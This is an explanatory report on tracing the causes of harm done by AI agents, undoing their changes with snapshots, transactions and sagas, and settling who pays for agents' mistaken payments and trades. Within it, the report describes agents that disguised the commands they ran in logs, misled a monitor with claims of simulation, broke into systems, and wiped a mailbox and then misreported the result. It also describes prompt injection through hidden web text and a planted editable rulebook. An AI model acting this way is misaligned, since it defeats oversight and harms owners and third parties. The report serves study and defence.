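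The obvious test would be to rerun the agents with that belief corrected, but METR could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just led an attack, but this left one of the more interesting explanations untested. A company in this position should keep a secured copy that investigators can run in isolation.

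### Software that looks for the faulty step

Reading transcripts of this length takes people a long time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. In each log, annotators marked the agent at fault and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

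Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the error in a log: giving it the whole log at once, giving it the log step by step, and repeatedly halving the log to narrow down the location. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

Those scores date from the time of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and current models may do far better. The investigations of 2026 give a more recent but rougher idea of what automated analysis can do, because the investigators had to depend on it. They used it mainly to find suspicious actions, which is easier than finding causes.

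METR used AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of its analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Some transcripts were partly false because the agents they recorded had found a way to make the log show one command while they ran another. METR's classifier found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, but missed other cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Anthropic's first automated search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. A later scan of 481 million found all four incidents.

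The agent's reasoning can also mislead the software that reviews its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half. Software that looks for causes should therefore first review the actions without the agent's explanation.

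None of this would be sufficient evidence of cause by itself. Even software with a very high score on Who&When could miss the cause, because the benchmark looks for one step whose correction would have saved the task. In the example with two credentials, correcting either mistake alone would not have saved the database, so neither counts as decisive. A confirmation step would have saved it, but that step never happened, so it isn't in the log. It seems better to treat the software's answer as a lead. A person can then find the step in the receiving system's records and rerun the agent with that step changed. How a court would weigh such findings is a separate question.

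### Several agents with several owners

Investigation gets harder when the agents belong to different people. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents of Chaos* by giving six agents email accounts, lasting memory, access to a chat server and wide control of their own machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail, and eleven case studies describe what went wrong. Because the researchers were trying to cause failures, the study shows what can happen but not how often.

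In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its whole mail setup without the owner's knowledge. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still recoverable. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers whose agent software allowed unrestricted commands, or the company that trained the model.

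The but-for test helps identify causes, even if it can't settle who should answer for the harm. Without the request, the agent would have had no reason to touch the mail. A rule that only the owner can order deletions would have stopped it, and a tool for deleting one message probably would have too. The request, the missing rule and the missing tool were all causes, but different people controlled them. An owner who investigates alone can change the access rules but may never learn about the other causes.

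The cause of harm can also pass from one agent to another. In a second case, an outsider persuaded an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the outsider could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with another agent without being asked. If the second agent had later done damage, its owner would have found an instruction from the first agent in the log. Evidence of the outsider's role would have been in the first agent's records and in the editing history of a document that neither owner controlled.

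Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face similarly knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it, even though it reconstructed more than 17,000 records. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found credentials among its agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the same OpenAI server name and outside storage account appeared in both investigations.

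Reruns are also less informative with many agents. To replay one agent faithfully, an investigator needs its model, instructions and memory as they were when it acted. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own instruction files, so the current files may not be the ones that led to the harm. The agents were also responding to each other's messages, so one different message in a rerun may change every later reply. In the OpenAI case, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and a rerun could not be expected to reproduce the same week of activity.

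An investigator can still test one link at a time by replaying the exact messages one agent received, with one of them changed. This shows whether the message mattered to that agent, but not whether another agent would have done the same a few minutes later. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, if any one of ten agents would have broken in by itself, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. A credential that all ten needed has a degree of 1, so the investigator should look first at what the agents shared.

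## Stopping an agent and repairing the systems it changed

Finding the cause of a harm can take weeks, and repairs usually can't wait that long. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers can often end an outage without knowing its cause, for example by moving work off a faulty machine or reverting a recent change. Engineers can often repair damage from an agent without knowing its cause too, as long as the repair doesn't destroy evidence that investigators will need later.

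### The order of work

Suppose the furniture maker discovers that its paying agent has been settling forged invoices, and that three of the agent's helpers are still running. The company should work in this order:

1. Stop the agent and every helper it started.
2. Revoke their credentials, along with any others they could have read.
3. Copy the evidence: the logs, the agent's memory and instructions, the documents it read, and the damaged records as they now stand.
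4. List what the agent changed, and which people and systems have since relied on those changes.
5. Repair the changes, then check the result in the systems that hold the data.

Stopping the agent comes before revoking its credentials, because an agent that can't use one credential may look for another, as the PocketOS agent did. A platform that can't reach the agent's operator has to start by revoking the credentials.

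Stopping an agent doesn't recall requests it has already sent. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system for agents that work through ordinary screens. When a user pauses the agent and changes its task, TaskVM raises a counter and discards any action the agent proposed under the old number. A payment that has already reached the bank still goes through. The furniture maker should therefore ask the bank about every request that has no recorded reply.

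Revoking an agent's authority is simpler if services check the whole chain of delegation, as the bank did for the helper's timber payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) limits an agent to what every party in its chain may currently do, so cancelling the paying agent's authority also stops its helpers. But a password the agent found in a file was never part of the chain, so the company has to replace it separately.

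Restoring first can destroy evidence. If a technician resets the agent's computer to last night's backup, the forged invoices that arrived today disappear, along with any changes to the agent's instructions. Writing a backup over a damaged database may also overwrite deleted rows that a specialist could have recovered. But someone who finds a deletion still pending at Railway should cancel it immediately, because cancelling destroys nothing and the 48-hour window for doing so is running out.

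Restoring first can also erase work that people have done since the mistake, which is why the company needs the list in the fourth step. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for systems of several agents, builds much of this list while the agents work. The software logs each action and links it to the later steps that depend on it. When a step fails, it follows the links, alerts the affected agents, and rolls back or replans that part of the task. The links cover only steps inside the system. If a clerk saw a false payment in the ledger and told a supplier that its account was settled, the company will learn this only by asking the clerk.

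### Snapshots, held transactions and sagas

A snapshot is a copy of a file or system that software saves before an agent acts. If the action turns out to be wrong, somebody can restore the copy, but this also removes any changes other people have made to the file or system since it was saved. Suppose an agent changes a chair's price from £80 to £8, and a colleague then adds a stool to the same price list. Restoring the snapshot corrects the chair's price but deletes the stool.

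A three-way merge avoids this by comparing the saved copy, the version the agent left and the current version. Comparing the first two shows what the agent changed, and comparing the last two shows what the colleague changed. The software can then reverse the chair's price and keep the stool. If the colleague has also changed the chair's price, the edits overlap and a person has to decide.

Waghmare and Sufi tested both methods on four versions of a text file. In all four, when a later edit changed a separate paragraph, restoring the whole file erased that edit, while the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When the later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict for a person to resolve. They also tried restoring the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent did. This never lost later work, but it left the agent's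 mistake in place whenever someone had since edited the file.

A database transaction can prevent the conflict by holding changes back until someone has checked them:

1. The software opens a transaction before the agent's first change.
2. The database applies the changes provisionally, while other users still see the old data.
3. A person or a program inspects the result.
4. The software either commits the changes, which makes them permanent, or rolls them back, which discards them.

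Other people can't build on changes they haven't seen, so rolling back a transaction before it commits doesn't undo any of their work. But they may have to wait for records that the transaction has locked, so keeping it open is a poor fit for a check that takes a day. The database also can't hold back an email or a payment that goes through another company's system.

A saga suits longer tasks that involve several systems. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the idea for databases in 1987. Each step takes effect immediately and has its own compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. With steps T₁ to T₅, compensating actions C₁ to C₄ and a failure at the last step, the sequence is:

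T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, T₅ (fails), C₄, C₃, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent sells the furniture maker's last oak table for £300. It reserves the table, charges the customer's card, marks the order confirmed and emails the customer a delivery date. Then the dispatch fails because the courier has no van. The accompanying table lists the compensating actions in the order they run.

| Completed step | Compensating action | What remains |
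|---|---|---|
| 4. Email a delivery date | Email a correction | The customer has read the first message and may have taken a day off work |
| 3. Mark the order as confirmed | Mark it as cancelled | The record shows an order and a cancellation |
| 2. Charge £300 | Refund £300 | Both entries stay on the statement, the customer lacks the money until the refund arrives, and the seller may have lost a card fee |
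| 1. Reserve the table | Release it | Another buyer who saw "out of stock" may have gone elsewhere |

Undoing the actions in reverse keeps the systems consistent during the repair. If the agent released the table before cancelling the order, another customer could buy it while the first order still counted as confirmed.

Before issuing a refund, the agent must also check with the courier that the dispatch failed and that the reply wasn't simply lost. Otherwise the customer may get both the table and the refund. A compensating action can also fail, for instance because the customer has closed the card account, and then a person has to take over. The company could avoid the worst of the remaining effects by sending the email after the dispatch. In general, the steps hardest to reverse should come as late as the task allows.

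### Systems that apply these methods to agents

Chan and colleagues point out that a company can benefit from rollback tools even if nobody else adopts them. Researchers have built several such tools for agents, but the evidence that they work is uneven.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so software should let the agent act and then let the user undo the action. Their system, GoEx, can hold a database transaction open until the user commits it. An open transaction can make other users wait, so GoEx can instead ask the language model to write an undo command. To test that command, the model also writes a small imitation of the database, and GoEx runs the action and the undo on it in isolation. The model writes both the command and the imitation, so one misunderstanding could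 make the command wrong and keep the test from revealing it. For files, GoEx uses Git, which records successive versions. The paper reports no benchmark results.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to tasks that several agents share, using the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. If one of the five bookings fails, the software cancels the earlier ones and replans the affected part. It keeps confirmation numbers and cancellation terms outside the model's working text, because models can lose track of such details in a long task.

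Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems, including a family dinner and a wedding, not on real bookings. They compare individual schedules and give no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM correctly handled a traffic alert on the wedding day, although they call the schedule from OpenAI's o1 model feasible. Kang and colleagues later adapted SagaLLM's compensation method and tested it on the customer-service tasks they used for POLAR. Average task scores rose in seven of the eighteen combinations of model and industry and fell in the other eleven. They caution that their version is not a validated reproduction.

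The evidence that undo helps an agent is stronger for STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. It scores how badly a service is doing:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. Before a repair, the software records the state of the service. The repairing agent then runs at most 20 commands. If the service hasn't crashed and severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty repair raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

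With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 test problems when it could undo a failed repair before trying again. It solved three when it could try again without undoing the failed repair, and two when it could try only one repair. Most of the improvement therefore came from undoing failed repairs. The sample is small, and a current model might need fewer attempts.

STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in a second test suite, but this result is weaker evidence. In eight problems, it cleared the artificial fault by restarting the affected components, which Chen and colleagues concede may not work for real faults.

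*STRATUS* proves that severity never ends up higher than it began, but the proof assumes that every undo is exact and covers only the states before and after each attempt. If a failed repair takes a shop offline for five minutes, undoing it doesn't bring back the lost sales. A repair that deleted customer records might not raise severity, and the software would then keep the repair. *STRATUS* reports only benchmark tests. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, some similar agents run in live services, but every report on them comes from the operator that built the agent.

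With TaskVM, the user specifies what should change and what must stay the same, and a separate model then checks fresh screenshots for both. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, TaskVM met every condition in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for two ordinary agents, but it took more than twice as long as either. It restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that tested this. The ordinary agents had no restore function and never restored it in their three and five trials. In a separate stress test of 18 harder variants, the only failure was in a rollback task.

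These systems differ in how they treat an action that nobody can undo, such as the customer's email in the oak table example. GoEx limits the agent's access, so a user could let it read email but not send any. However, GoEx selects which credentials to release by matching words in the user's request, which is a crude check. STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo or replaces them with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The same rule would block an email or hold it in an outbox.

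TaskVM would send the email and treat a cancellation message as compensation. It marks actions such as final payments as irreversible and locks them, so users don't expect the undo button to reverse them. SagaLLM pairs every step with a compensating action and has no separate way to handle steps that can't be compensated. Its designer would have to notice that a correction doesn't give the customer back a day taken off work.

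### What an undo command can miss

All these systems depend on undo commands that do what people expect. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with Git, SQLite (a small database program), and three web browsers.

In Git, a commit is a saved version, and a common way to undo one is to step back to the previous version. This worked for ordinary commits. When the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, stepping back restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was pending. If a colleague had committed after the agent, stepping back removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. Waghmare and Sufi's registry had rated the commit tool R1 (restorable).

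The SQLite tool for changing records committed each change before it returned, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to cancel. Writing back a saved value worked, and a condition in the command prevented it from overwriting any later change to the record.

In another SQLite test, the agent created a table and a second user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the second user's row. A program that only compared the restored database with the original would have reported a complete recovery.

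For the browsers, Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore function.

| Where the text was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, unsaved | Recovered | Recovered | Lost |
| Editor with formatting, unsaved | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Text box that saved every change in the browser | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |

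The unsaved text was gone in all three browsers when they opened the page afresh instead of restoring the tab, so how the page stored its text mattered as much as which browser they used. They ran Safari differently from the other two, so the difference may not be entirely due to the browser.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, and most of the cases use two sample texts. The cases show that an undo command can fail, but not how often. The later changes also came one at a time, so the tests don't cover a colleague editing a file during the recovery.

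Running an undo command therefore doesn't prove that the system has recovered. A company should test the command on a copy of its own system before relying on it, including a case where somebody has worked on the data after the agent did. The test should check separately that the agent's mistake is gone and that the later work is still there.

### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring the agent itself is also risky, because it can return the agent's memory to an earlier state without undoing what the agent has done since. Suppose the software saves the paying agent's memory at 14:00. At 14:02 the agent pays a £320 timber invoice, and at 14:03 it crashes. The software restores the 14:00 memory, in which the invoice is unpaid, so the agent pays it again and the supplier receives £640 in total.

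Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses that record to limit what an agent may retry after a restore. The record has to be stored outside the agent's memory, or the restore would erase it too.

The bank can also refuse a second payment with the same identifier. This works if the identifier comes from the invoice number. If the agent invents a new identifier for each attempt, the repeat looks like a new payment. Comparing the text of the two requests is also unreliable, since a language model may word the second one differently.

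An agent can also repeat a completed action when there has been no restore. In Chang and Geng's wedding problem, a driver reached the airport at 12:40. After a traffic alert at 1:00, DeepSeek's R1 model produced a new schedule that had him set off for the airport again. SagaLLM guards against this by keeping a permanent log of completed actions, which it consults when it replans. An agent without such a log could make the same payment twice.

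### Whether easy undo makes people careless

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because they have insurance. Making an agent's actions easy to undo could also make people less careful. GoEx is designed to move the check from before an action to after it, although Patil and colleagues accept that for some work, such as an audit report, it may be better to check the process.

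Taking less care can be sensible when errors can be undone. Suppose one task in a hundred goes wrong at a cost of £1,000, and a £2 check prevents half of these errors. The check saves an average of £5 per task, so it is worth doing. If undo recovers 90 per cent of each loss, an error costs only £100 and the check saves an average of 50p, which is less than its price. A company that adds undo and drops the check reduces its average cost per task from £7 to £1.

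This reasoning fails if the company overestimates how much undo can recover. If undo recovers only half of each loss, an error costs £500, so the check would save £2.50 and dropping it would be a mistake. Yang and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on undo if they can't see which effects it can restore, so TaskVM previews what a rollback would change and marks what it can't reverse. Regular recovery tests would also give the company a realistic figure to replace the 90 per cent.

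The reasoning also fails if other people bear the losses that remain after a repair. The furniture maker may not count the customer's wasted day off when it decides whether to check the courier's availability first. Better labels don't solve this, but making the company pay for the remaining losses would give it a reason to take care. The case for checking irreversible actions beforehand is unchanged, since undo recovers nothing.

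There is little direct evidence on whether being able to undo an agent's actions makes people careless. Yang and colleagues had 37 people supervise an agent through TaskVM and through an ordinary chat window, using recorded runs so that the agent behaved the same way in both. With TaskVM, people rated their control over recovery higher (5.56 out of 7, compared with 4.63 for the chat window) and trusted the agent more. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM and two with the chat window. But participants' own interventions initially succeeded equally often, in 12 of 35 scored attempts with each interface.

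Yang and colleagues treat the equal rates as a sign that neither version of the test was easier. The result also shows that people can feel more in control without intervening more successfully. The study didn't measure how carefully participants checked actions beforehand. A company could measure this by slipping harmless test errors into the approval queue and comparing how many its staff catch before and after it introduces undo.

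## Reversing payments, trades and contracts

A company can restore its own price list without asking anyone, but a payment or sale involves another party, who may have acted on it since. Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays £2,000 for the wrong oak, and the supplier cuts the boards to size before anyone notices. The bank could return the money in seconds, but the supplier would be left with boards that nobody else wants. Reversing a transaction therefore requires both a mechanism and rules on who can demand a reversal, how soon they must do so, and who bears the cost. A saga can issue a refund as a compensating action, but the rules determine whether a refund is owed.

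### A mistaken purchase under US rules

Suppose a customer in the United States asks a shopping agent to buy a laptop for under $500 and gives it her payment details. The agent buys one for $900, and the shop delivers it in working order. Her rights depend on how the agent paid.

If it used a credit card, federal law limits her liability for unauthorised charges to $50, and the card issuer has to prove that she authorised a charge. But *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, notes that the limit doesn't cover charges by someone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Her agent had actual authority to spend only up to $500. According to the law firm FKKS, apparent authority depends on what her own conduct gave the shop reason to believe. The shop saw a valid card and no spending limit, so it could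 argue that the agent appeared to have her permission. Both sources describe the question as unsettled for AI agents.

She can also dispute a charge on other grounds, usually by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. American Express' *How to Dispute a Credit Card Charge* lists goods that never arrived or arrived defective, and refunds that a shop promised but didn't pay. None of these grounds covers a working laptop that matches the order, so she would have to rely on the shop's returns policy. She should return the laptop unused, because under the doctrine of ratification a court may treat someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act as having authorised it.

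If the agent paid by debit card or from her bank account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 applies instead, and banks follow it through Regulation E. National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* quotes the definition of an unauthorised transfer. Someone other than the customer must have made the transfer without actual authority, and she must have received no benefit from it. The $900 payment exceeded the agent's actual authority, but the bank could argue that the laptop was a benefit.

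The larger obstacle is an exception in the same definition. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Giving an agent a login looks much like giving a person a card or code. A lawyer could object that software is not a "person", but the customer would probably bear the loss even then, because the bank could reply that she made the transfer herself, using a tool.

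The exception matters because the ordinary protection is generous. The bank must prove that she authorised the transfer. If it can't, she loses at most $50 if she reports the problem within two days, and at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After 60 days, there is no limit on her loss.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct "errors", which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may end up covering the cost of agents' mistakes. The laptop purchase seems hard to count as an error, because the bank sent the right shop exactly the amount the agent requested. It would be an error if the agent had requested $500 and the bank had sent $900.

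The case is harder when an agent is hijacked, for example when hidden text on a web page leads it to send $900 to a fraudster. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, a customer whom a fraudster tricks into revealing her login has not "furnished" it, so she keeps her protection against unauthorized transfers. The guidance doesn't directly address a customer who willingly gave her login to a genuine agent that a fraudster then tricked. Extending the protection to her seems fair, since she was no more careless than someone who fell for a fake email. In the meantime, she should tell the bank at once to stop accepting the agent's instructions, because the exception for furnished logins doesn't cover transfers made after that notice.

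### Bank terms and signed mandates

Banks have started to set their own rules on who is responsible for an AI agent's errors. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require agents to identify themselves and label their traffic, and make the customer responsible for an agent's errors even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". Wells Fargo told its customers in November that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

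These terms have less effect than they seem to. Customers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and under JPMorgan's terms, the limits on liability don't reduce the bank's duties under applicable law. So if a transfer is unauthorised under the Act, the bank must still bear most of the loss. The terms matter more where the law is unclear or already leaves customers exposed to losses. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported in December.

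Some banks avoid the dispute by refusing the transaction. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that in October, four of the largest US banks were blocking agents that used a customer's login. Outside agents could see accounts but not move money on their own. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) adds that JPMorgan blocks purchases by agents whose users have simply given them a card number. Agents were already shopping with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

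American Express chose to cover agents' purchasing errors. It told Fortune (2026) in April that customers who felt protected would make more purchases on its network, and that agents would improve. It also expects fewer disputes, because its developer kit gives payment credentials only to verified agents and checks the cardholder's identity first. The company can afford this coverage more easily than a bank that must deal with any agent holding a customer's password.

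Whoever bears the loss, somebody has to establish what the customer asked for. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, a problem bankers discussed in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with signed mandates. In the original design, a cart mandate fixes the exact goods and price, and the customer signs it if she is present at checkout. If she won't be present, she signs an intent mandate beforehand that limits what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

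With an intent mandate, the signed record would include the $500 limit. An August article in Fortune (2026) describes a retailer checking such a record at checkout and stopping any purchase that breaks the user's rule. If the shop sold the $900 laptop anyway, the mandate would show that the agent had no actual authority. It would also weaken the shop's claim that the agent appeared to have authority, since the shop could have read the limit.

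The same record would help the bank if the customer had signed for $1,000 and later regretted it. But a mandate is much less useful when the instructions are vague. If she asked for "a good laptop for a student" under $500 and got a poor one for $480, the purchase would be within every signed limit. A mandate also supplies only evidence, so the law, or the contracts between banks, shops and customers, must still determine who pays when an agent breaks a mandate.

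### Payments that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that a bank or card network stands between buyer and seller, but some newer payment methods, such as stablecoins, remove that intermediary. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Once the token's network has confirmed a transfer to somebody's private wallet, no bank can reverse it.

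| How the agent paid | Who can reverse it | The customer's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer, through a dispute | The agent may have had apparent authority |
| Debit card or bank account | The bank, for unauthorised transfers and errors | She gave the agent access |
| Stablecoin to a private wallet | The recipient, by sending the money back | She has to find the recipient, who may refuse |

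Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, which stops the recipient from spending them but doesn't by itself return the money. A court can order a refund if the customer can identify the recipient. In Waghmare and Sufi's classes, the same mistaken purchase might therefore be R2 (compensable) if made by credit card from a shop that accepts returns, but R3 or R4 if made by stablecoin.

The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose newer payment methods on their own to save money, and that US consumer law may not cover some or all crypto payments. The association has an interest in making this warning because its members earn money from the older methods, but the legal gap is real. An agent that saves its user a 2 per cent fee may also give up the user's right to dispute the charge. A user can prevent this by limiting the agent's payment methods as well as its spending.

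### Cancelling trades on an exchange

Stock exchanges dealt with mistakes by automated traders long before shopping agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, puts trading between 2:40 and 3:00 at about $56 billion. More than 20,000 of these trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed with the industry's self-regulator to cancel all of those trades and let the rest stand.

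Nobody trading that afternoon could have known that the cut-off would be 60 per cent. Suppose a share was worth $30 at 2:40. A trader buys 1,000 at $10 and sells them minutes later at $25, for a profit of $15,000. The purchase was 67 per cent below the earlier price, so the exchange cancels it. The sale was only 17 per cent below, so it stands. The trader now owes 1,000 shares that he doesn't have. If he has to buy them at $30, he loses $5,000. A trader who expects this may stop buying in a crash, when buyers are most needed. The regulators' staff reported that fear of cancelled trades was among the reasons firms had withdrawn.

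In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that set the thresholds in advance:

| Number of stocks affected | How far from the reference price a trade must be |
|---|---|
| One to four | 10 per cent for shares up to $25, 5 per cent up to $50, 3 per cent above that |
| Five to 20 | 10 per cent |
| More than 20 | 30 per cent |

The reference price is usually the last price before the disruption. When an event affects many shares, trades must be further from that price to be cancelled, presumably because a broad fall is more likely to reflect real news and cancelling the trades would disrupt more people.

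On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large trading firm, began sending orders that nobody intended because it had installed new software incorrectly. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Under the rules, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of those stocks, where prices had moved at least 30 per cent from the day's opening. Knight had to honour the other trades. It lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue within days.

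Although nobody doubted that Knight's trades were mistakes, most of them stood because the thresholds depend on how unusual the price was, not on whether one side had erred. The firms that sold to Knight at ordinary prices had no reason to suspect a mistake, and many had probably traded again by the time Knight stopped. Setting the thresholds in advance also protects an exchange from pressure by whichever member has lost the most. The rule doesn't help the owner of an agent that buys the wrong shares at a fair price, so a business whose agent trades needs its own limits on how much the agent can buy.

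### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows what can happen when a platform reverses trades without such a rule. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied about 98 per cent of its market-making trades, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program stopped making new offers for trades between ether and bitcoin, and the existing offers ran out over six days.

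B2C2, a trading firm, used software that based its prices on other offers. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each if the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04. On 19 April, a shortage of offers caused Quoine's platform to classify two customers as no longer able to cover their loans. The platform automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's 10 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the going rate would have brought in about 12 bitcoin.

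Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and returned both currencies. B2C2 sued, and the court held, by four judges to one, that Quoine had broken their contract. The platform's terms stated that filling an order was "irreversible", and the judges found that this bound Quoine as well as its customers.

Quoine relied on a sentence elsewhere on its website that let it cancel a trade at an "aberrant value". Quoine had posted the sentence in a statement about risks without telling users that their contract had changed, so the court held that it was not part of the contract. Even if it had been, it would not have applied, because it covered prices that Quoine's system had got wrong, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price that Boonen had programmed. The court also refused to read into the contract an unwritten right to reverse abnormal trades, because this would contradict the word "irreversible".

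Quoine's other main argument relied on the doctrine of mistake. Singapore law can release a party who was mistaken about a basic term of a contract if the other party knew of the mistake, or if the other party ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But two programs had made these contracts around midnight, and neither side knew about them until morning.

The majority therefore considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected his choices. The majority asked whether he had written it knowing, or in circumstances where he should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept 10 bitcoin, and had meant to exploit this. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The court also considered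 anything he learned up to the moment of the trades, so that a trader can't notice an error and leave the program running to profit from it. Boonen had learned nothing by then, and his email to Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown" didn't count because he sent it the next morning.

The majority doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, but the court considered this a mistake about the circumstances of the trades, not about their terms.

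Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Any trader would have recognised a serious malfunction at once, as Boonen did. Mance thought B2C2 should give up the windfall, particularly since nobody had suggested that returning it would harm B2C2 or anyone else. The majority replied that this test requires imagining a meeting that never happened, between parties who had chosen to let programs trade for them without a final review.

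Mance's result seems fairer on the facts, because B2C2 had hardly relied on the trades before Quoine reversed them. But the majority's approach stops an exchange from deciding afterwards which prices were reasonable, and Quoine could have avoided the problem by properly adding a cancellation rule to its terms. The ruling settled only that Quoine was in breach, because the trial had left the amount of compensation for later. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself because its price had risen so much.

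The majority's method is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the programmer did not choose the agent's particular offers and the same instruction can lead to different ones. The part of the test about later knowledge is easier to apply. If the furniture maker sees its agent repeatedly buying from a supplier whose listed price has an obviously misplaced decimal point, and lets the agent continue, the company knows of the mistake regardless of who wrote the software.

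### Laws written for automated contracts

Most US states, though not New York, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step, and it lets two such agents form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing. A company therefore can't get out of a purchase just because no employee saw it.

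Section 10 of the Act gives individuals a way out of some mistakes. It applies when a person makes an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The person can then avoid the transaction if they:

1. promptly tell the other party about the error and that they did not intend to be bound;
2. take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the other party asks;
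3. have not used or benefited from it.

Suppose a customer ordering a chair on a shop's automated order page types 11 instead of 1, and the page charges her immediately. Section 10 lets her cancel if she reports the error promptly and returns the chairs unused. She could not cancel under that section if the page had first shown "11 chairs, £880" and asked her to confirm. A contract can't remove this right, so the shop's simplest protection is to add a confirmation page.

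The section fits a shopping agent poorly because it covers an error by "the individual", and in the laptop example the agent, not the customer, made the error. She could argue that her agent's error counts as her own, but the shop would reply that its checkout page showed the price and her agent confirmed it. Where section 10 doesn't apply, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake apply under the Act, which again raises questions like those in Singapore.

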